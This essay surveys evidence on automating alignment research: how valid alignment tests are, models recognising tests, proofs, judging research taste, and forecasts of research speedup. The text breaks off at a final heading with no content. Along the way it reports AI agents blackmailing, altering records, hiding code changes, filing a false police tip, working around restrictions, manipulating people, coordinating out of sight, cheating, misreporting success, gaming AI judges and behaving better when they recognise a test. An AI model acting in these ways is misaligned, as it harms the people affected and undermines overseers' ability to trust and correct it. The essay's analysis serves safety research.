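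They see the same pattern in a released model. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the tests, and it almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations very different from that training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

The advice set achieved its result with about 1/28 of the data, so a better idea greatly reduced the training needed. Careful writing also mattered. Before training, Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the constitution more closely, and without that step the misbehaviour rate was 19%. This is good evidence for the value of cognition, but without the audits the researchers would have had much less reason to think the advice had taught the model anything general.

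*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason not to rely on tests that resemble the alignment training. Models given identical alignment training generalised to different values when they had first been trained on documents describing different principles. A benchmark close to the alignment training might miss this difference completely.

Successes like the advice set may also be uncommon. Writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey is judging from experience and gives no success rate. This doesn't contradict Kutasov and colleagues, who tried many variants of their training data and reported what worked best.

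A good score on tests for known failures also doesn't show whether a model has failures that nobody has thought to test for. After Claude models improved greatly on the original blackmail tests, researchers writing on Anthropic's alignment blog explored a wider range of simulated workplaces. They found agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. Developers can build benchmarks for these failures now that researchers have found them.

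Unknown failures are also the hardest part of judging a company's overall risk. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training.

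The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Still, if the risk rating is low mainly because the model's abilities are limited, the rating becomes less reliable with each more capable model, even if alignment scores stay the same.

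### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the company's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2, one of its newest models. An AI investigator examined the model's internal activity during automated audits, and an AI judge scored the findings. In 43% of the transcripts, the judge concluded that the model had privately treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a real choice. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

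These percentages don't measure how misleading the audits are, because a model might notice a test and still behave as it would have otherwise, as the constitution asks Claude to do. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried to measure the effect on Claude Fable 5.2, released alongside Mythos 5.2. In an environment that gave the model an obvious chance to cheat, it did so in 34% of attempts. When peralice added a line explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, this fell to 7%. The same line had barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it.

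The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line may have worked partly as a hint about what the researchers wanted. But a second comparison supports the same conclusion. On a benchmark made up of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. Yet Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable scoring. peralice's impression is that the two models lie, overclaim and exploit weak scoring about equally often. If so, most of the threefold difference on the benchmark reflects how easily Fable 5.2 recognises a trap.

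The problem is easy to write down. Let w be the share of tests that the model recognises, t its rate of misbehaviour when it recognises one, and u its rate when it takes the situation as real. Then

measured rate = (1 − w)u + wt

Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't recognise a test (u = 10%) and never when it does (t = 0). At first it recognises no tests. One training method halves u to 5%, so the measured rate is also 5%. Another leaves u at 10% but makes the model recognise 80% of tests, so the measured rate is 2%. A laboratory that keeps the method with the lowest measured rate will choose the second, even though it did not improve real behaviour. The more methods the laboratory's agents try, the more likely they are to find one that lowers the measured rate in this way.

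Evaluation awareness also weakens claims about rare failures. About 30,000 trials without a failure would normally rule out a failure rate above one in 10,000. If the model recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well in those, about 300 of the 30,000 trials are informative, and they rule out only failure rates above 1%.

Researchers can sometimes spot evaluation awareness in the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Lindsey says Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team is therefore putting more effort into monitoring models' internal activity. If researchers could suppress the internal signs of awareness and repeat a test, the change in behaviour would help them estimate u.

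### When realistic tests do real harm

One way to stop a model from recognising a test is to make the test more realistic, with live websites and people who don't know an experiment is under way. But then the model's mistakes can affect those people.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes actions that Claude took on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

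Other testers have had similar trouble. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue,” But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers* (Moody, 2026) describes a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents tried to manipulate people using human identities they had invented.

Suspending internet access was a reasonable response, since the owners of those websites had never agreed to take part. But it probably makes the tests less valid. A simulated website is likely to be easier to recognise than a real one, and an agent without internet access has no strangers to deceive. The incidents were informative because the environment was real. Building convincing replacements takes people's time as well as computing power, so a shortage of good test environments could hold up alignment research even at a company with plenty of GPUs.

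### No final trial

Medicine has two advantages here. A molecule behaves the same way whether or not it is in a trial. Patients know they are in a trial, and their expectations can affect how they feel, but researchers can account for this by giving some of them a placebo and not revealing who got the drug. The equivalent for an AI model would be a test that it can't tell apart from real work.

Medicine also has a final trial. In Phase 3, researchers choose an outcome in advance, such as survival, and compare it between patients who received the drug and patients who didn't. They can then check which earlier tests predicted the outcome. This is how they learned that animal studies of the stroke drug tirilazad had been misleading.

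Alignment has no agreed outcome of this kind. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers haven't settled on a way to measure the risk that more capable AI systems will try to weaken people's control over them or take over completely. She adds that companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. Researchers also can't use the most serious outcome to calibrate a test, because the purpose of testing is to prevent it.

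The contrast has limits, because drug trials can also miss rare harms. If 3,000 people take a drug in a trial and none has a serious side effect, that rules out only rates above about one in 1,000, so doctors and regulators keep watching for rarer side effects after approval. But they know from the trial roughly how well the drug works. An AI company that releases a model after good benchmark results has no comparable evidence about how the model behaves in real use.

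### Checking tests against real use

Alignment researchers can reply that they don't need a trial that takes years, because they can change a software test within days and compare its results with how models behave in use. Hepatitis C researchers waited about a decade for a practical way to test drugs in cells, whereas OpenAI wrote its new evaluations during a pause in staff access to the misbehaving model. Evaluation awareness is also less of a problem in real use, where most of what a model does isn't a test.

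Anthropic's experience with Claude partly supports this reply. Anthropic found the blackmail problem in Claude 4, traced it to a gap in training, and tested fixes on separate audits as well as the original tests. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored 0% on the blackmail test and similar ones. Kutasov and colleagues say this cycle is now standard practice at Anthropic. They also acknowledge that their audits can't rule out situations where Claude would choose to take catastrophic action.

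But a company can learn from real use only if it notices what goes wrong. Philadelphia's police called a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable", even though the tip was sent to a public authority and wasn't carefully hidden. METR's reviewers also saw examples, not in the public version of the risk report, that led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

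Outside researchers also depend on companies to disclose incidents. Moody describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on tasks together. OpenAI apparently knew about this for many months before it became public. During that time, independent researchers couldn't compare the incident with the company's test results.

Quick rebuilding therefore works best for failures that are common and easy to see, such as flattering users or inventing facts. A company with millions of users can collect thousands of examples and check whether its benchmark predicted them. But it may have no examples of sabotage that a model hides well, or of a failure that happens once in a million tasks, until the harm is done.

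Companies could make better use of the evidence they have by predicting the rate of each common failure before release, measuring it in use, and publishing both numbers. A company that releases three models a year would get only three comparisons from overall scores, but 30 from tracking ten kinds of failure. These comparisons wouldn't be fully independent and would cover only visible failures, but they would check predictive validity more directly than another audit in a simulated workplace.

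## How can alignment research without a score be judged?

Most of the agents' successes so far have been on problems that can be scored automatically. In the rest of alignment research, someone has to check a proof, run an experiment or weigh an argument to decide whether the work is right. Proofs are the easiest of these to check and arguments the hardest.

### Proofs

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Finding a proof had taken more than 160 years, but the Lean community certified this one the next day after several independent checks.

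In work like this, thinking is the bottleneck. Unless the checker has a bug, it will reject every wrong proof, so an agent can write a thousand of them and waste only computing power. On a noisy benchmark, by contrast, trying more candidates makes it more likely that a bad one will score well by luck.

The same approach works for software. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found. Such work used to take experts years. Verifying the core of one operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years.

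A proof checker confirms only that a statement follows from its assumptions. People still have to decide whether it is the statement they wanted. This is easy for the Riemann hypothesis, since the statement is short and mathematicians agree on what it means, but it is harder for software. One of Claude's proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof doesn't cover multithreaded programs or larger inputs, and it doesn't show that the programs give the right answers.

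In alignment, the main difficulty is stating what to prove. Nobody knows how to write "this model never deceives its users" in Lean, because that would take an exact definition of deception that fits every conversation the model might have. Researchers have proved narrower claims instead. For example, *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) proved lower limits on the accuracy of tiny models trained to pick the largest number from a short list.

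Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, studied debates in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. They proved that if both sides play perfectly, a judge with time for only a short check can settle much harder questions (technically, a polynomial-time judge can settle any problem in PSPACE). But Bowkis and colleagues point out that methods like debate assume a person can judge each small step correctly. In alignment research, experts may disagree even about these steps.

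Proofs may be useful sooner for the software around a model. A company could require a proof that the program confining an agent never lets it contact a website outside an approved list. The proof would hold however clever the agent was and whatever it was trying to do, but it wouldn't show that the agent behaves well on the approved sites.

### Carlsmith's plan

Experiments give weaker assurance than proofs, but other people can repeat them, and they often make a wrong prediction obvious. Neither proofs nor experiments help much with what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, such as an argument that a safety plan covers every way a far more capable model could escape control.

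He proposes automating empirical alignment research first, since people have a good record of judging that kind of science. Companies could then use many of the automated researchers to improve evaluation, and use the better evaluation to automate conceptual research.

One way to judge alignment research without a score is to help people evaluate it directly, for example by having AI systems point out its flaws. Carlsmith is unsure how far such help can go. He finds it hard to imagine average online crowdworkers judging new string theory research, even with this help.

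The other way is to judge the agent that produced the research. Researchers can study how an agent behaves on tasks they can check, and learn to predict how it will behave on tasks they can't. Suppose they plant a flaw in each of 100 experimental papers and an agent finds 95 of the flaws. That is some reason to trust its opinion of a conceptual paper, provided they have also shown that the skill carries over to conceptual work.

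The plan could fail if the agents are scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims of their own, because they might then sabotage the research or hold back their best ideas. Carlsmith also worries that alignment is a young field with few examples of good work to train on, and that companies may not give the research enough time, staff or computing power.

In the discussion of the essay, one commenter objected that good experiments already depend on conceptual work. The commenter had looked up how long cells take to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells, and found about one millisecond in some sources and about ten in others. Repeating both experiments would only confirm both numbers. According to the commenter, the shorter time is how long the chemical takes to drift out of the gap between cells, not how long cells take to reabsorb it. To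 find a systematic error like this, someone has to think of it.

Carlsmith replied that it matters how people can check an idea, not how much thought it took. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but physicists could check it with mathematics and observations. If an AI suggested that the one-millisecond experiments measured the wrong thing, a laboratory could probably test that too.

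The commenter answered that people can usually check a flaw that an AI reports, but not its claim that there are none. Carlsmith thinks other sciences have the same problem, so companies have a commercial reason to solve it. That may be true, but tests with planted flaws measure only how well an agent finds the kinds of flaw that people thought to plant.

### How good studies can add up to a wrong answer

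At the end of such a research programme, someone has to decide whether the next model is safe to use. Bowkis and colleagues call the basis for this decision an overall safety assessment, an estimate, based on all the evidence, of the probability that the model isn't scheming. They describe two kinds of error that could make this assessment misleading even if the agents are honest.

Some of the errors would be in individual studies. If companies train agents to produce research that people approve of, the errors that remain will mostly be ones that people miss. Agents also make mistakes that a person is unlikely to make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it. A reviewer might not think to check file names.

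Bowkis and colleagues cite company figures showing that models already misreport their work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of attempts. People can catch most such errors fairly easily today, but Bowkis and colleagues expect this to get harder as agents take on work that is harder to check.

Even if researchers do every study soundly and report its uncertainty honestly, people can combine the studies badly. Suppose researchers initially think there is a 50% chance that a model is scheming. They run ten studies, each with a test that 90% of safe models and 30% of scheming models would pass, and the model passes all ten. The table shows how likely the model is to be scheming under three assumptions about the tests. Scheming models pass a faulty test as often as safe models do.

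| Possible faults | Chance that the model is scheming |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.002% |
| Each test has its own separate 10% chance of being faulty | 0.01% |
| There is a 10% chance that all ten tests share the same fault | 9% |

Someone who overlooked the shared fault would underestimate the risk about 5,000-fold. Running another hundred studies with the same possible fault would leave the true risk at 9%.

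Human researchers share assumptions too. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed that light travels through an invisible aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct themselves, because a misaligned model could be in use before anyone notices the mistake. This argument is strongest for rare or hidden failures.

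Bowkis and colleagues show how a false verdict could arise but don't estimate how likely it is. Copies of one model probably share more errors than a group of people does, though nobody has measured how many more. A laboratory could reduce the overlap by using models from different companies, but these would still share much of their training text and the field's usual methods.

### Two remedies

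Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways to train agents for work that people can't judge reliably. One is to train them on similar tasks that people can judge and hope the skill carries over. For instance, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, which might make it better at designing new ones. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent learns to predict a bad measure. People would also have to judge the harder task to find out whether the skill has carried over.

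The alternative is to break a hard question into easier ones. To decide whether a model is scheming, a person might have to judge the relevance of an experiment on a smaller, deliberately misaligned model. That judgment is easier than the whole question, but experts could still disagree about it. People then have to combine the answers, and Bowkis and colleagues say existing methods don't handle shared errors well.

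They also suggest having an agent write a few new studies that capture what a large body of research found. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from these studies alone, and the score would be how well it did. People would have much less to read. But if the original conclusions were wrong, the agent would be rewarded for reproducing the errors.

Researchers could test the remedies on questions that an expert can answer but other people can't. If a method helps non-experts reach the expert's answer, it might also help experts with questions that are too hard for them. In another proposed test, one team uses agents to hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team tries to find them.

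### Can models pick the better proposal?

Choosing what to work on is one of the hardest parts of research to score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can tell which of two proposals for alignment or other AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5.

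At first the researchers hardly agreed. When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, others had the same preference only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues then had the researchers discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores, and kept only pairs of proposals where a researcher felt strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree 77% of the time on the 92 pairs that remained.

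Claude Fable 5 did best among the models, matching the researchers' choice 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so even this result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Most other models' results were statistically indistinguishable from chance.

Some of the models' errors look fixable. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. If Baig and colleagues calculated both figures the same way, it got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right, far fewer than guessing would. The models seemed to pick whichever proposal answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on these 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

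The researchers had about ten minutes to read and discuss each proposal. One reader of *TASTE* objected that this was too little for a considered opinion, and that the models also did little reasoning and apparently couldn't search the web. Baig and colleagues analysed recordings of the discussions and attributed 17% of the disagreements to one person misreading the proposal. They attributed another 23% to different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work on new cases, and an experiment could settle some of these.

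A judgment can also match researchers' views and still be wrong about which research will succeed. In Wen and colleagues' study, agents made progress in directions that experienced researchers had dismissed.

Choosing a concrete approach within a direction is also a problem. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six language models write more than 90,000 proposals from the research literature available in 2025, and compared them with human papers published in 2026. The models often picked the same tasks and general methods as the human papers, but rarely the same concrete approach. This comparison could penalise good ideas that nobody else had, but experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest ratings to those that no human paper resembled.

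### Two rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 on whole research projects. They gave it the main question from each of two unpublished papers and asked an author of each paper to review the result. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, which is close to alignment research. The other was about detecting when tabular data no longer resemble what a model was built to handle.

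Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on its own thinking, and GPUs for experiments. The agents did all the engineering and ran hundreds of experiments, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The reviewers thought the initial ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early ones. But the agents tested those ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, gave up on them quickly, and wrote papers about the negative results. One reviewer called it "a huge leap" to claim that no method could work after a few failed attempts.

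A shortage of experiments was not the main problem. The agent studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both agents spent less than half of their thinking budget. AI reviewers also told them about many of the flaws that the human reviewers later raised. Over about 15 rounds of revision, an agent's own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again with a better design.

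This is only weak evidence that AI models are better at judging research than at doing it. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. The most lenient tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its recommendations too much weight. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* found that the tool scored accepted papers only 0.25 points higher than rejected ones on average, compared with 1.52 points for human reviewers. The comparison favours human reviewers, since their scores help decide which papers get accepted.

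Human review is unreliable too. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two committees at a leading AI conference reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. For their own study, they avoided some of this noise by choosing reviewers who had spent months on the same question. But these reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach.

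Two papers are also a very small sample. Another run, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had many of the same problems, except that it used its whole thinking budget in about two days. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), two members of the team, acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they are known for a particular position in the debate about AI automating its own research, which could have influenced the study. Still, the agents' unused budgets and five-hour exploration don't depend on a reviewer's taste.

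### Runs that people can't follow

Arcadia Impact, the group whose agents designed their own harder tests, has studied how well people can judge what happens during a run. A run typically lasts about 16 hours and produces a couple of hundred submissions. At ten minutes each, a person would need about 33 hours to read 200 submissions, roughly twice as long as the run.

In one run, agents tried to teach a model new combinations of concepts without making it less coherent. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. Arcadia's team then paused copies of the agents at various points and asked what they were trying to do. One agent had stopped its own work to copy a competitor. Another had decided that the score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten nearly identical versions, hoping for a lucky result.

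A more open-ended task went much worse. Agents had to gather evidence and write a blog post arguing that Claude had spread its own opinions among AI safety researchers, and an AI judge scored the post. After about 150 submissions, the post had hardly changed. The agents had worked out how the judge scored it and kept resubmitting the same text to get a higher score by chance. When the researchers told them to do good science instead, they went back to chasing the score.

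A second attempt with a different model had the same problem, and the researcher dismissed it as a failure. This time the researcher was too pessimistic. One agent had restarted with an empty memory and begun collecting data from a forum where alignment researchers publish. It then lost first place on the leaderboard and went back to trying to raise its score.

So people misjudged runs in both directions. Asking the agents about their aims helped, although an agent could lie, and the question might affect the answer. This evidence comes from only a few runs by one group, and the blog-post task may have encouraged bad behaviour by fixing the conclusion in advance.

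The agents' increasingly incomprehensible reports are another obstacle. One reader suggested that an agent submit instructions instead of a finished solution. A second agent would follow them, and its result would determine the score. The first agent would have to explain its method clearly to score well, though perhaps only clearly enough for another AI.

### Would better models solve this?

Judging research takes thought, so better models might be better at it. More reasoning already helps some models. Fable 5's accuracy on TASTE rose from 48% at its lowest reasoning setting to 60% at its highest. In early trials by Kirgis and colleagues, Opus 4.8 wrote much worse papers when it couldn't reason before answering. A model that never misreads a proposal and knows all the earlier work would also avoid some of the disagreements among the human researchers.

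But newer models haven't clearly improved. When Sarah Wang repeated the TASTE test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The results show that a model can be much better at mathematics and programming without having noticeably better judgement, though there were too few pairs to show that judgement is getting worse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes Astra as highly intelligent but unwise, and very good at producing what an AI grader will like. If that's right, it would be risky to have another AI judge Astra's research.

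Carlsmith expects that any AI capable of escaping human control could also do alignment research at the level of top human experts. Even if a future model does have excellent judgement, a company would still need evidence that it was getting that quality of work.

TASTE couldn't fully provide this evidence, because a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose points whenever it was right and they were wrong. If the researchers who set the answers and those who checked them were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, 77% agreement would mean that each group was right about 87% of the time, so a perfect judge would score only about 87%.

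A better test is to ask models questions whose answers only become known later. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research projects completed after a model's training data end. Researchers could ask the model which of two proposals would work, or what an experiment would find, and compare its answers with the results and with experts' guesses. A model that consistently beat the experts would deserve some trust. Agents could run new experiments to provide more questions.

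Better thinking could therefore remove much of the limit on research that experiments will eventually settle. For purely conceptual research, people would have to assume that the model's good record on testable questions carries over. That assumption would be hardest to check for predictions about models that people can no longer control.

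## How much faster could alignment research become?

Some plans for controlling advanced AI leave most of the alignment work to AI. A company would build systems that do research about as well as people and have them work on alignment at great speed before building much more capable systems. OpenAI's Superalignment team, for example, planned to create "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and, as Lermen recounts, to scale it up with vast amounts of computing power. Such a plan can work only if the systems do enough alignment research before much more capable ones arrive.

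### Most of the work in 6 to 12 months

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* argues against researchers and forecasters who expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. They assume that AI's abilities are the main limit on alignment research, so productivity will rise along with the risks.

A simple calculation shows how that assumption leads to such a short period. If output per month doubles every d months, and has done so for a long time, the last w months contain this share of all the work so far:

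share = 1 − 2^(−w/d)

Lermen estimates that effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, doubles every 3.7 months. The computing power available to AI laboratories doubles about every seven months, and better algorithms halve the amount needed for a given performance about every eight months. If the output of alignment research grew as fast as effective compute, the last six months before any deadline would contain 67% of all the alignment work done by then, and the last 12 months would contain 89%. If output grew by 30% a year instead, the last 12 months would contain only 23%, and it would be a mistake to save the work for the end.

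*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* argues that structural barriers hold back automated alignment research more than a lack of intelligence does, and that useful progress depends on building institutional capacity.

Some company decisions fit this argument, and a smarter model would not have changed them. OpenAI reportedly gave its Superalignment team a small fraction of the computing power it had promised. For outsiders, the barrier is access to evidence. Anthropic gave the reviewers for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) access to a great deal of internal data, but then redacted more than half of the evidence they found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers.

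But this is a better reason not to rely on AI capability alone than to expect a small speedup. Institutions mostly affect research by deciding how many people, agents and GPUs to put on a problem, and whether to act on the results. A company's leaders can reverse some of those decisions quickly, but hiring and training enough people to judge the agents' work would probably take longer than the critical period.

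### Three stages

Suppose a company removes every institutional barrier. Amdahl's law still limits the speedup, and it is easy to extend to three stages. Take a project that spends 50% of its time on thinking, 30% on running experiments and 20% on judging the results. If thinking becomes 100 times as fast, experiments become twice as fast and judging stays the same, the project takes

0.5/100 + 0.3/2 + 0.2 = 0.355

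of its original time, so it is 2.8 times as fast. Judging now takes 56% of the remaining time and thinking about 1%. If judging also becomes ten times as fast, the total falls to 0.175 and the project is 5.7 times as fast. Experiments then take 86% of the time.

Those shares are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. The table applies the same speedups to other invented projects.

| Project | Thinking | Experiments | Judging | Speedup, judging unchanged | Speedup, judging 10 times as fast |
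| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The example above | 50% | 30% | 20% | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| Fixing a failure that has good benchmarks | 70% | 25% | 5% | 5.5 | 7.3 |
| Watching agents on tasks that last for days | 20% | 60% | 20% | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Deciding whether a model is safe to release | 30% | 20% | 50% | 1.7 | 6.5 |
| Purely conceptual research | 60% | 0% | 40% | 2.5 | 22 |

Faster judging could speed up conceptual research the most, but that is also where people would find it hardest to tell whether the faster judgements were any good. The calculation counts only time, so a company could make judging ten times as fast in this sense just by checking a tenth as carefully.

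Better thinking can also reduce the work in the other stages. If agents choose experiments well enough to need only half as many, they also have half as many results to judge, and the first project becomes 5.6 times as fast. Making judging ten times as fast would give almost the same gain, but people would have to trust a quicker judge.

At 2.8 times the old speed, 6 to 12 months of research would equal 17 to 34 months at the old pace. At 5.7 times, it would equal roughly three to six years. Both are large gains, but neither would be enough if solving the problem takes several decades of research at the old pace.

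The calculation leaves out that a company can run many projects at once. Total output could then grow much more than the speed of any one project, if the projects don't wait for each other and someone can judge them all. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine what the agents find. Ten times as many projects could then need ten times as many people for the first and last steps.

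Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents thinking continuously would produce about a trillion tokens a day, while 1,000 full-time researchers could read about 100 million words a day. A supervisor doesn't need to follow every thought a researcher has, but even if only one token in 100 needed a human reader, the company would need about 100,000 readers. Lermen also warns that people tend to stop double-checking after the first few results turn out to be right.

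### How much has AI sped up research so far?

The best evidence comes from capabilities research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal performance data, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The public estimate relies mainly on an internal index of capability benchmarks. The estimated speedup ranges from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies.

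Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers must have become. Cotra works at METR but wasn't part of the assessment. Capabilities depend on better algorithms and on the computing power used for training. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress, and she uses a range of two to three times. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, and output is the square root of their product, then raising output two to three times through labour alone takes four to nine times as much labour.

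Further improvements also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so Cotra guesses that doubling the pace of progress now takes about ten times as much research labour. Informal reports from Anthropic's staff put the figure at about 12. Even so, doubling the pace is a very large effect.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the doubling rules out the strongest version of the view that a shortage of experiments is a serious limit, on which extra labour would make little difference unless computing power sped up too. He still finds it plausible that computing power will become the bottleneck a bit later.

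The elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing power makes his point more exact. If the two have equal weights and the elasticity is 0.5, more thinking could at most double the rate of output, which is the bottom of Cotra's range for algorithms. If the elasticity is 0.8, 5 to 14 times as much thinking would raise output two to three times, which fits the staff's reports well, and output could not exceed 16 times its original rate. At an elasticity of 1 there would be no ceiling, but the evidence so far would look much the same.

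Researchers also disagree about whether labour caused most of the acceleration. According to Lorica, METR's team was confident that faster growth in *training* compute didn't explain it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points instead to the compute used for research. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to give them more GPUs for experiments. He calculates that the extra compute would bring AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

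Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, doubling progress requires 3.5 times the labour if compute stays fixed, but only twice the labour if the number of research GPUs also doubles. Davidson's argument assumes that only labour sped up. If Tadepalli is right, the doubling of progress is much weaker evidence that thinking can substitute for experiments.

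METR saw data that might help settle this, although its reviewers and Anthropic's researchers were both very unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence. The reviewers found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, so readers can't check this conclusion, which is the most important one here.

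### The AI Futures Project's forecast

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, models the automation of coding separately from the automation of research taste. The distinction is useful because faster coding lets a company run more experiments, if it has the GPUs, while better taste lets it learn more from each one.

For coding, the model forecasts when a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead originally estimated this from the length of the coding tasks AI could complete (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They were unhappy with that method, partly because nobody knows what length would be enough. In August they added estimates based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up software engineers, and they prefer the latter.

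METR's assessment cast doubt on the forecast less than three months later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took it to mean that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Even the most aggressive version of their August forecast had given this less than a 4% chance by November. All of them now expect an AI in 2027 that could replace a company's best human researchers, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. If both happen in 2027, less than a year would separate them, which is about the length of the critical period.

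Their simplest method extends the recent trend in research taste and gives a date of July or September 2027. When they kept only the runs of the full model that matched the 1.7-fold speedup, the median date moved to February 2027. In the median run, AI's research taste matched a median researcher's by September 2026.

That last figure is inferred from the overall speed of progress, and direct tests don't clearly support it. Recent models scored close to chance on TASTE, the test of choosing between safety research proposals. Models may have better taste in capabilities research, where they can learn from many scored results, or something other than taste may have caused the speedup. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn of possible errors, and they haven't reached strong conclusions about why their earlier forecast was wrong.

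They also don't forecast how fast alignment research will go. They think companies aren't on track to align an AI that can replace their own researchers, and they want an industry-wide pause or at least a slowdown. So their short timelines don't support a plan that relies on AI to finish the alignment work in time.

### METR's tests of judgement

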